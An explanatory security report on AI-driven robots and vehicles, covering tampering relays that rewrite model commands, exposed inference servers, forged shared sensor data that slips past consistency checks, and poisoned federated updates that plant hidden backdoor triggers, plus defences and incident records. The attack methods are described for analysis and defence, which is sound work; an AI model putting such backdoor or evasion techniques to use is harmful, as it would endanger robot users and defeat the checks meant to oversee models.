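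The danger is greatest when a program acts on the answer. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write a model's response as

r = (x, c)

where x is the text that a person reads and c is the command that the program carries out. The program runs whatever c it receives, with no evidence that the model wrote it. In their own test relay, the researchers changed c and asked the same model to rewrite x to match, so the result read naturally. When they did this to an AI agent that was repairing Django, a widely used web framework, the altered repairs passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69 per cent of cases.

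*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 428 real relays. The researchers bought access to 28 and found the other 400 free in online communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen relays touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) was more reassuring on this point. It examined 3,332 answers from 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no inserted code. The two results are compatible, because if one paid relay in 28 inserts code, a sample of 20 will contain no such relay about half the time. The test also used ordinary, isolated requests without bait, which a selective attacker might leave alone.

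The researchers did find other discrepancies. Four relays returned commands to use a tool even though the request had forbidden it, which could cause an unrequested movement in a robot. Answers differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that didn't. A cheaper model, changed settings or hidden instructions could each explain the difference. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the relays had added text or inflated the count.

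Luo and colleagues propose that the model's provider sign each command, so that a small program on the customer's machine can reject any command that was changed on the way. In their test, this caught every alteration, rejected no genuine answers and added 0.0167 per cent to the response time. But customers can't adopt this on their own because the provider has to produce the signatures. A signature proves only where a command came from, so the program would still accept a wrong command from a model misled by a printed sign.

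*The Proxy Knows Too Much* suggests running the relay on hardware that can attest to its software, so that the customer can check what the relay does before sending anything. This needs no help from the model's provider. However, it is vulnerable to the TEE.fail attack, in which someone with physical access to a server extracted its attestation keys. A dishonest relay operator may well have that access. A robot maker can avoid the problem by buying directly from the provider, but must then pay the provider's price.

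### Inference servers open to the internet

An attacker who controls the inference server, the machine that runs the model, doesn't need to intercept traffic. Many of these servers accept requests from anyone. Most published counts of them cover Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own computer, which has no built-in login. Ollama is safe enough while only that computer can reach it, but some owners expose it to the whole internet when they make it reachable from other machines.

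SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint scan with the company Censys, published in January 2026. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, the scan found 175,000 servers, nearly a third of them in China. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated an older search by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, with the same search engine, Shodan. NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Cyera.

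| Date | Count by | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos, through Shodan | 1,139 |
| January 2026 | SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,000 |
| April 2026 | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, through Shodan | More than 25,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera | About 300,000 |

The counts were made too differently to show a trend. A scan that runs for months collects addresses that a single search misses, and one server can appear under several addresses. Even the two Shodan searches are hard to compare, because Shodan became better at recognising Ollama between them, although the person who ran the second search doubts that this explains a 22-fold rise. The safest conclusion is that there were tens of thousands of open servers in 2026, and probably more.

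About 48 per cent of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan supported tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to run code or fetch data. This doesn't prove that the owners had connected any tools, but if they had, a stranger could use those tools by sending the model a request.

Cyera published its estimate when it disclosed a flaw in Ollama on 5 May 2026. An attacker could, without logging in, make Ollama return parts of its memory, which might hold other users' conversations or passwords for other services. The developers had released a fix on 25 February, but it protects only the servers whose owners installed it.

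Liu, Shou and colleagues found direct evidence that people look for open AI services and use them. They set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and strangers used two billion billed tokens through them. These users also put themselves at risk. Their traffic included 440 sessions with a coding agent, which exposed 99 passwords or keys to whoever ran the relay. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was set to act without asking for approval.

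#### Copied messaging code

Large models often run as several programs, sometimes on several machines, that pass messages to one another. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, had all unsafely decoded these messages with pickle, a Python format that can store program objects as well as plain data. Rebuilding an object can run instructions contained in the message, so anyone who could send a message to the program could run code on the server.

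The Hacker News (2025) traces this pattern, which Oligo calls ShadowMQ, to a flaw in Meta's framework for its Llama models. The flaw spread because developers copied files from one project to another, in places line for line. The UniPwn attack on Unitree's robots relied on the same basic mistake, since the set-up program ran a Wi-Fi password as a command. Developers can prevent it by using a format that holds only data, but they then have to define every kind of message explicitly, which pickle does not require.

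#### Management controllers

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and usually its own network connection, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off. Administrators use it to restart a server or reinstall its operating system remotely. An attacker who controls it can do the same, and could replace the model that a fleet of robots relies on. Wiping the server's disks doesn't remove the attacker, because the controller's software isn't stored on them.

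In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the management controller software that AMI supplies to several server makers. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login and had a severity rating of 10 out of 10. Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers on the internet. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have used, the first entry for a management controller. The listing doesn't identify the attackers or their targets, so it doesn't show whether anyone reached an AI server this way.

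In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malware that hid in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and repeatedly erased the servers' disks.

### When the link goes down

A device that depends on a remote model or a human helper also needs a plan for when it loses its connection. A robot on the pavement can do little to distinguish jamming from a crashed server or an ordinary dead spot in the mobile network. An attacker can also cut off the operator, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) records for the Vision 60 robot.

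A late answer can be worse than no answer. If a robot moves at 1.5 metres a second and the model takes three seconds to answer, the robot will be 4.5 metres from where it took the picture. It should therefore record when it sent each image and discard any plan that arrives too late.

The best-documented failure of this kind on public roads came from a power cut rather than an attack. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human helper that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but so many requested confirmation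 at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

By this account, the cars could still drive and the helpers were still working, but the system failed because all the cars needed help at once. If a team can answer 80 requests a minute and a power cut raises requests from the usual 50 a minute to 200, the backlog grows by 120 a minute. After two minutes, 240 requests are waiting, and the next car waits three minutes. Hiring enough people for the worst day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo instead said it would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. That reduces the number of requests, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, when a check may be most useful.

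A maker can also put a smaller model on the device to take over when the link fails. The smaller model uses battery power and makes more mistakes, so it should probably have a narrower job, such as getting a robot to a safe place to wait. Stopping at once is simpler, but it lets anyone with a jammer halt the robot. A delivery robot can stand still if it loses its connection on the pavement, but halfway over a crossing it needs to be able to reach the kerb by itself.

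## What happens when machines share sensor data or training updates?

In cooperative perception, vehicles send one another what their sensors detect, so that each can allow for things hidden from its own view. For example, a delivery robot behind a parked van can use data from an oncoming car that sees the road the robot has to cross. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates into a new model for all the devices. In both cases, someone who controls one machine can affect the others without approaching or breaking into them.

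### Why a valid signature isn't enough

Vehicles can share raw LiDAR points, a list of detected objects, or a feature map, which is the intermediate grid of numbers that a neural network computes from the points to detect objects. Raw points carry the most detail but need the most bandwidth. Most research now uses feature maps.

A vehicle's signature on a message proves who sent it but not that the contents are true. An attacker who owns or has taken over a participating car can falsify the data before the car signs it, so the false message carries a genuine signature. Attestation could show that the car is running unaltered software, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, consider it too slow for data that vehicles exchange 10 to 20 times a second. Attestation also wouldn't reveal that someone had aimed a laser at the car's LiDAR to make it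 detect a nonexistent car, because unaltered software would sign that false report too.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) simulated attacks by one dishonest participant. The attacker invented a vehicle in 300 cases and erased one in another 300. Each case had three to five connected vehicles, including the attacker and one victim, and the target was less than 30 metres from the victim.

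| What the vehicles share | Success at inventing a vehicle | Success at erasing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When vehicles share lists of detected objects, an attacker can easily add a false car, but leaving out a real one has no effect if an honest vehicle also lists it. When vehicles share raw points or feature maps, the attacker's data can change how the victim's software interprets data from the other vehicles. The success rates for invented vehicles come from a lenient test that counted any overlap between the detected object and the intended spot as a success.

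The researchers also recorded data from three real cars on a test track and inserted the false data afterwards. In this emulation, Baidu's Apollo software stopped for a ghost car at a right turn. In a merging scene, it failed to give way to a car that the attacker had erased, and reported a collision.

In the proposed defence, each vehicle shares a simple map that marks the ground as free, occupied or unknown. The software raises an alarm if the combined data show a car where an honest vehicle sees empty road. According to the paper's abstract, this check detects 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, but the detailed results show detection rates of 81 to 84 per cent for attacks on raw points and feature maps. The attacker in these tests could forge its own map. The check fails if no honest vehicle can see the spot. In the simulations, honest maps covered 99.9 per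 cent of the area within 10 metres of the victim, but they would probably cover less on a road where few cars take part.

### False data that pass the check

An attacker can avoid the alarm by moving a real car slightly instead of inventing one. If a car 4.5 metres long appears half a metre to the side of its true position, it wrongly covers a strip of free road measuring

4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 square metres

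The map check ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, because even untampered maps never match perfectly. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao limited each shift to half a metre, the check detected only 5 to 13 per cent of attacks.

Such small errors matter because the victim's tracker and predictor extend them into a false path, as they do with a distant LiDAR ghost. In a driving simulation where the victim could react, it braked for no reason in 9 of 12 tests, slowing by 11.7 km/h on average. In 4 of 10 other tests, it braked dangerously late for a stopped vehicle that the attacker had made appear to be outside its lane.

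Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose comparing the vehicles' feature maps only around objects that could affect the car's path, so that a small change isn't lost in a large map. This caught 49 to 84 per cent of the half-metre attacks on recorded driving data, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. At ten checks a second, that would mean a false alarm every two seconds for a single object. The method runs fewer checks by skipping objects on which the car's own sensors agree with the shared result.

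A more basic weakness of peer comparison is that the most useful messages describe what the receiver can't see and so can't check. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this verification asymmetry in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*. Their attack leaves the data intact where the victim has a good view and falsifies the rest. On benchmark data, it passed two published peer checks nearly every time without access to the victim's model. Their new check also follows objects over time, looking for sudden appearances and jumps, and keeps a trust score for each sender. It caught more than 90 per cent of these attacks.

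Zhang, Zhang and Mao doubt that attacks in blind spots do much harm, because the false objects tend to be far from the victim, more than 20 metres away in their example. That is reasonable for a car in open traffic, but less so for the robot behind the van, whose blind spot begins a few metres away and includes the lane it is about to enter.

All these attacks ran on academic software, in simulation or on recorded data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues mention road trials of vehicle communication in Germany, France, the United States and Japan, but give no figures for cars in everyday use. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) argues that designers should treat consistency checks between vehicles as a core requirement, which is easier to do before the systems go on sale.

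### Poisoned updates and hidden triggers

Some ordinary products already use federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has used it for word prediction and suggested replies on Android phones, and Apple for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard. Hospitals and banks have also used it to train models without pooling their records. These uses are very different from steering a robot, but the method would suit a fleet of robots whose owners don't want to upload video of their homes.

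In the basic version, the server averages the updates from n devices:

new model = old model + (update₁ + update₂ + … + updateₙ) / n

A device can send any numbers it likes, whatever its data. Suppose that nine devices send 1 for one of the model's parameters and a tenth sends −19. The mean is

(9 × 1 − 19) / 10 = −1

so one device has reversed the direction of training. The median is still 1, because the two middle values of the ten are both 1. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 1. Krum, another robust rule, chooses the update closest to its neighbours and again gives 1. The server could instead cap the size of each update. With a cap of 2, the −19 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.7, which is too small but has the right sign.

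Some attackers want to ruin the model, while others want to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, such as a sticker, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Testing the model on ordinary images doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Researchers had reported that hidden triggers work better when they are split, so that several devices each teach the model one piece of the pattern. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that the earlier comparisons also used more attackers for the split triggers. They separated the two effects in 875 simulated training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Splitting the pattern among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions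 were equally well tuned.

Models trained on pieces of a trigger pattern typically responded to a single piece 86 per cent as often as to the whole pattern, so a tester who tries only the whole pattern will miss several working triggers.

### Why the median can fail

The value −19 is easy to reject because the honest devices all agree. Real updates vary, so an attacker can send a false value within the normal range. Suppose that eight honest devices send 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, whose mean and median are both 1. If two attackers each send 0.5, the median falls to 0.85. A filter that removed the attackers' values would also remove the honest device that sent 0.5.

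Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this into an attack. As *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) sets it out, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of honest updates from their own devices' honest results, then all send

μ − zσ

where z is small enough to look ordinary. With 20 per cent of the participants, this cut the accuracy of an image model by 50 per cent. The same approach planted hidden triggers without reducing accuracy.

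The small shifts add up because they recur in every round of training and affect every parameter at once. If the median is off by 0.15 in each of a million parameters, the whole update is off by 0.15 × √1,000,000 = 150. *SpectralKrum* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of rules that treat each parameter separately. The attackers' errors accumulate because they all point the same way, unlike honest participants' errors, which largely cancel out.

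The median can also fail without an attacker. If five devices send −1 and four send 1, the mean is about −0.1 but the median is −1, which ignores four of the nine devices. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured the effect on a model that reads handwritten digits. It also tested an attack in which 5 of 25 participants copied one honest participant, so no filter could distinguish the copies from the original. The table gives the trained model's accuracy in each experiment.

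| Rule | No attacker, similar data | No attacker, differing data | Copying attack, similar data | Copying attack, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |

When the machines' training data differed, the supposedly robust rules for combining updates did worse than the plain mean. Without an attacker, models trained with these rules learned to recognize only the most common digits. A fleet could have the same problem if most of its robots worked in dry cities and a few in snow.

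Karimireddy and colleagues suggest splitting the updates into small random groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. The averages are more alike than the original updates. But one attacker corrupts the average of a whole group, so with groups of two, attackers who control 10 per cent of the devices can affect up to 20 per cent of the averages.

How much participants' data can differ before accuracy falls sharply depends on the task. *Giskard* (2026) simulated 100 participants, 25 of them malicious and able to see every honest update, which is more than a real attacker would normally see. On handwritten digits, a median rule reached 97 per cent accuracy when participants had similar data and 93 per cent when their data differed considerably. Accuracy fell to 18 per cent only in an extreme case, where about half the participants had mostly one digit. On small colour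 photographs of ten kinds of object, the same considerable differences cut accuracy from 57 to 17 per cent, not far above guessing.

### How many devices would an attacker need?

An attacker could plausibly control a quarter of the devices in a simulation of 100, but not a quarter of those running a popular phone app. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that a quarter of the users of Google's keyboard would be 250 million devices. In its simulations, when 0.1 per cent of devices trained on false data and updates were simply averaged, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points on three datasets. With robust rules for combining updates, accuracy usually fell by less than 1 point even when 1 per cent of devices were malicious, and a simple cap on update size protected as well as more elaborate rules.

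These results are a useful corrective, but they cover only attacks that lower general accuracy, not hidden triggers. Attackers who sent crafted updates did more damage. With only 0.01 per cent of the devices, they cut accuracy under plain averaging from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent on one dataset. Two of the researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for hidden triggers, found that leading defences can fail when only some devices take part in each round, as happens in practice, although older methods are still enough in some conditions.

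The argument from numbers also assumes that attackers can't easily capture many devices at once. One certificate may have given access to hundreds of thousands of Shark vacuums. Nobody has reported that those vacuums train a model together, but if a fleet that did had a similar flaw, an attacker could control most of its devices. In a small fleet, an attacker needs far fewer devices, since capturing four delivery robots gives control of 10 per cent of a fleet of 40.

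Privacy protection makes bad updates harder to find. An update can reveal the data behind it, so many designs use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that rules such as Krum need to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In its design, each device sends a short summary of how its model responds to test patterns, and the server compares the summaries instead. This matched the existing rules in simulation, but devices still upload their full updates for the final averaging, and the researchers did not test an attacker who forges the summary. *Giskard* computes a median without revealing anyone's update. Its worst-case estimate, with 1,000 participants of whom 10 per cent are malicious, is that a participant would exchange 392 gigabytes to find the median when each participant supplies a single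 number. That is too much for a robot on a mobile connection.

Google has since changed how it trains models for its Android keyboard. In the system now in use, described by Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data and protected servers do the training. Phones no longer compute updates, so an attacker can't send an arbitrary one, but can presumably still upload false data. The training adds random noise and limits how much the model can reveal about one phone's data. This should also limit the harm one phone can do, but not the harm from thousands acting together. The servers rely on Intel and AMD hardware protection, the kind from which the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys.

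Whichever method a maker uses, it can test each new model on trusted data, release it to a few devices first and keep the old version ready to restore. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recommends these steps. They delay improvements but should catch a general fall in accuracy. They would catch a hidden trigger only if the test data contained the pattern that activates it or one of the first devices encountered that pattern.

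## How much of this has happened outside research?

An attack that works in an experiment may never have harmed anyone, so the kind of evidence matters. Malicious use is an attack on people who never agreed to a test. A disclosed flaw is a weakness that a researcher has found in a product on sale, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A laboratory demonstration shows an effect on equipment that the researchers control, sometimes outdoors on a moving car.

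| Attack route | Strongest public evidence | AI in the affected system |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS jamming and spoofing | Deliberate use on a large scale | None in an airliner's satellite receiver, some in drones |
| Weak passwords on home robots and cameras | Malicious use | Often present, but intruders didn't need it |
| Open inference servers and dishonest relays | Malicious use | The AI service was the target |
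| Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cloud faults in robots | Disclosed flaws, including those in Unitree, Shark and Vision 60 machines | Present, but the faults were in ordinary software |
| Lasers, sound and radio interference aimed at sensors | Laboratory demonstrations, a few on moving vehicles | Usually the perception software |
| Signs and speech that act as commands | Laboratory and stage demonstrations | The model was the target |
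| False shared sensor data, poisoned updates | Simulations and recorded data | The model was the target |

Researchers are still demonstrating new attacks in the laboratory. Ahmed (2026) reported one of the newest in October, in *PhantomTac Attack Tricks Robots Into Dropping or Crushing Objects*.

### Satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation (GNSS) has by far the longest record outside research. The best figures come from airliners, which automatically log the loss of a GPS signal. According to the *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, aircraft in its data programme lost GPS 30.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2022, 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, or about one loss for every 18 flights. The losses cluster around conflict zones, and one flight can have several.

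IATA received 67 per cent more reports of jamming from airlines in 2025 than in 2023, and 193 per cent more reports of spoofing, while the automatically measured loss rate rose by 43 per cent (IATA, 2026). These figures are hard to compare. The number of reports grows with air traffic and with crews' willingness to report, whereas a loss rate can miss spoofing entirely because a spoofed receiver still shows a position. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

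National counts depend on reporting rules too. India's government told parliament of 1,951 cases of GNSS interference between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. The count begins in November 2023 because the regulator ordered airlines to report interference that month. BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) described hundreds of GPS disturbances in Latvian airspace in June 2026.

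Some of these events have natural or accidental causes, such as solar storms and faulty television transmitters. But IATA says military forces are the largest source of deliberate interference that seriously affects civil aviation. Much of it is presumably aimed at drones and missiles rather than airliners, although IATA also accuses some states of continuing to jam and spoof civil aircraft after the UN's aviation agency asked them to stop.

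Often nobody knows who was responsible. On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft lost GPS for 19 minutes over the southern North Sea. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, an analysis by a flight-tracking service, places the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. The location would fit a transmitter on a ship, but it doesn't identify the ship or the motive. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes the jamming only as suspected.

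Even in an aircraft without AI, a false satellite position can set off a false "pull up" warning or shift the terrain on the pilots' display. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. Pilots can turn to radio beacons, inertial navigation and air traffic controllers. A delivery robot uses the same satellite signals but has nobody aboard to recognise a false warning, so the airline figures can't be used to judge how well a robot would cope with interference, though they do show how common it is.

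Ships and drones face the same interference. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and maritime analysts blamed GPS interference. In Ukraine, both armies routinely jam drones. Some drones now carry AI image recognition, partly as a defence against jamming, so that they can reach a target after losing their signals.

### Home robots and cameras

In 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. Ecovacs blamed passwords that the owners had also used elsewhere. Later that year, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke demonstrated that attackers could also break into the robots over Bluetooth and turn on their cameras and microphones.

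Intruders have broken into networked cameras on a larger scale. In late 2025 South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of breaking into more than 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses by exploiting weaknesses such as simple passwords. Many vacuums and some cameras use AI to recognise objects or people, but the intruders in these cases did not need to deceive it, because they could get what they wanted through the controls and video meant for the owners.

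*DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) describes a flaw that exposed data including live video, microphone audio and home maps. A customer found the flaw by accident and made it public, but an intruder with the same access could have exploited it secretly.

### What the database of robot flaws counts

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It records published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of its first analysis, which covers records up to 16 November.

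| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws exploitable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

These figures count disclosures, not attacks. In simplified form,

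records = flaws in products × share that someone finds × share of those that someone publishes

Cheap, popular robots such as Unitree's can have more recorded flaws than less secure ones. Reporting practices also vary. In a March 2026 study, researchers found 38 flaws in three consumer robots. They chose not to request a public identifier for any of them because they think the identifier system does little to get products repaired, so a database that relied on those identifiers would miss all 38.

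The 79.1 per cent also depends on what counts as a flaw. Flaw records mostly describe mistakes that a maker can correct in software. A LiDAR that accepts an attacker's laser pulse as an echo may have no such mistake, so the attack may never get a record. Physical attacks are therefore not necessarily rare just because only 8 of the 1,134 records describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

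The low share of fixes is more worrying, particularly since the figure for AI software is 90 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because anyone can inspect a repair to open-source software, whereas a robot maker can change its own servers without telling anyone. Some flaws with no confirmed fix may therefore have been fixed already.

The security company VicOne helped to build the database. According to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, researchers from VicOne's laboratory also organised the community's event at DEF CON. In the contest there, 16 teams recorded 25 successful solutions, and VicOne used the findings to shape an add-on for NVIDIA's robot simulator. VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits if buyers think robots are insecure. The database is open, though, so other people can at least check its records.

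### Does AI lower the skill an attacker needs?

Robots have been partly protected by how few people understand both their software and their hardware. In the March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI has removed this protection. They used an AI agent called CAI to test a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. They gave the agent access to each robot and the product's name, but no technical documents. The agent looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, wrote programs to exploit what it found. A human operator guided the work and stepped in for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers.

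The lawnmower had 9 reported flaws, the exoskeleton 12 and the window cleaner 17. Every lawnmower in the fleet stored the same login, which, combined with a poorly protected server, gave access to 267 connected machines. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone in range, and the available commands included motor control. An attacker might be able to turn off the window cleaner's suction while it was attached to the glass. Two of the exoskeleton flaws were identified only by reading the code, and one fault seen on the window cleaner's cloud platform could not be reproduced.

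The agent needed about seven hours in total. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, nearly five times as long. The speedup is useful, but much smaller than the abstract implies by describing flaws that would previously have taken "months of specialized security research". The times are also approximate and don't come from a controlled comparison. In the only human assessment the study mentions, an outside team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours.

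The agent may speed up experts without enabling beginners to carry out the same attacks. Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, who co-wrote the study, had already broken into Unitree's Go2 robot dog. They and their colleagues knew when the agent was on a promising path and when to stop it. To test whether the agent reduces the skill needed, researchers would have to give the same robots to beginners, some with the agent and some without, and compare the results.

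The robots were also easy targets. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an article by IOActive, the security company where co-author Lucas Apa works, reports that he and a colleague found the same kinds of fault in robots in 2017, including unsigned updates and services without logins. An agent that quickly finds such faults may do much worse against a better-secured robot.

Both companies profit from the study's conclusion. Alias Robotics, where most of the authors work, built the agent and a defensive product called the Robot Immune System, and the study recommends that such products adopt AI. IOActive sells security assessments of robots, and its article ends by inviting readers to ask about them. These interests are a reason for more caution about the time savings and the claim that "anyone" can now do this. They don't invalidate the flaws, many of which the researchers confirmed with working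 attacks.

Evidence from general-purpose models supports the broader claim better. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of the model found two zero-days, flaws that a maker doesn't yet know about, and that the company restricted it to reviewing and repairing code. Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Claude also found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips, and Caliptra's developers have since repaired it. A robot maker willing to look for its own mistakes can use the same abilities to find them before attackers do. But when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report their findings, the exoskeleton's maker replied that it wasn't accepting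 such reports.

### Why are so few attacks on AI perception known?

One explanation is that attackers have easier routes. Someone who wants to watch a family at home can try common passwords on thousands of cameras in an evening. The roadside laser that hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR required special equipment and considerable engineering, and it affected one car at a time. The known malicious cases fit this explanation, since jamming needs little aiming and no knowledge of the victim's software, and the camera intruders exploited simple passwords.

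The other explanation is that incidents go unnoticed or unreported. GNSS interference shows how easily that can happen even in aviation, where crews are trained to report problems. India had no comparable national count until its regulator required one. On 9 November 2026, GPSJAM, a widely used public map, stayed green even though 80 aircraft lost their signal, presumably because the disruption lasted 19 minutes, or 1.3 per cent of the day that the map covers.

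Home robots get far less scrutiny. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an unidentified outside client had been connected to the lawnmower maker's server for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. The client could have belonged to a contractor, another researcher or an intruder. The maker might be able to tell from its records, but an owner could not, and would have seen nothing suspicious in the garden.

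An attack becomes public only if someone notices the effect, recognises it as an attack and reports it. Suppose that people notice half of all attacks on robots' sensors, recognise a tenth of those as attacks and report half of the ones they recognise. The chance that any one attack becomes public is then

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent

If each attack independently has a 2.5 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none of N attacks does is 0.975ᴺ, which stays above 5 per cent until N reaches about 118. More than a hundred attacks could therefore happen without any becoming public. If half of all attacks became public, even five would probably produce at least one known case. Nobody has measured how often attacks are recognised or made public. Recognition matters most, because a car that brakes for a forged obstacle looks much like a car with a software fault.

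Spying is more likely than sabotage to go unreported. A stolen video feed may leave no sign, so the number of hijacked cameras and vacuums is probably well above the known figure. Investigators look into crashes, and a series of unexplained crashes at one junction would attract attention even if nobody suspected a laser. Attacks on vehicle perception are therefore unlikely to be both common and destructive, although occasional unexplained stops could easily pass for faults.

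Easier routes of attack probably explain more of the pattern, and AI agents may strengthen that explanation. Agents make it less work to search a robot's app or cloud service for security flaws, but a laser attack on a moving sensor still requires someone to stand by the road and keep the beam on target.

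## Which defences protect sensors and the software that reads them?

A defence inside a sensor can reject a false signal before it becomes a measurement. The software that reads the sensor receives only the finished measurement, so it may detect an attack but can rarely recover what the sensor missed. That is a good reason to start with the hardware, although it is also the slowest part to replace.

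### Random timing and fingerprints in LiDAR

An attacker can place a false point at a chosen distance only by knowing when the LiDAR will fire. Timing randomisation makes the firing time hard to predict by adding an unpredictable delay before each pulse. If the attacker's guess is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the false point moves by 15 metres, so a planned fake car becomes scattered points. Sato and colleagues consider synchronising with such a sensor virtually impossible. The defence adds little overhead because the sensor sends no extra light.

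Random timing doesn't stop a flood of pulses, which needs no synchronisation. Pulse fingerprinting makes flooding harder. The LiDAR sends two pulses separated by a random interval and accepts an echo only if its two pulses have the same interval. But a fast flood contains pairs with many different intervals. If false pulses arrive every P nanoseconds and the receiver tolerates an error of τ nanoseconds either way, then

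chance that a false pair matches = 2τ / P

If the tolerance is 5 nanoseconds and the attacker sends a false pulse every 100 nanoseconds, the chance of a false pulse falling within the tolerance is 10 per cent. Doubling the pulse rate doubles that chance. Overheating limits how fast an attacker's laser can fire, but Sato and colleagues avoided this problem by firing rapidly only while the sensor faced the target.

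A longer code would be harder to match by chance. Sato and colleagues explain why makers don't simply add pulses: twice as many at the same strength would double the laser's power, which could harm people's eyes. Dividing the original energy among the pulses keeps the power constant but makes each echo weaker. The light returning from a large surface falls with the square of distance, so if the sensor has to detect each pulse separately,

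maximum range ∝ √(energy per pulse)

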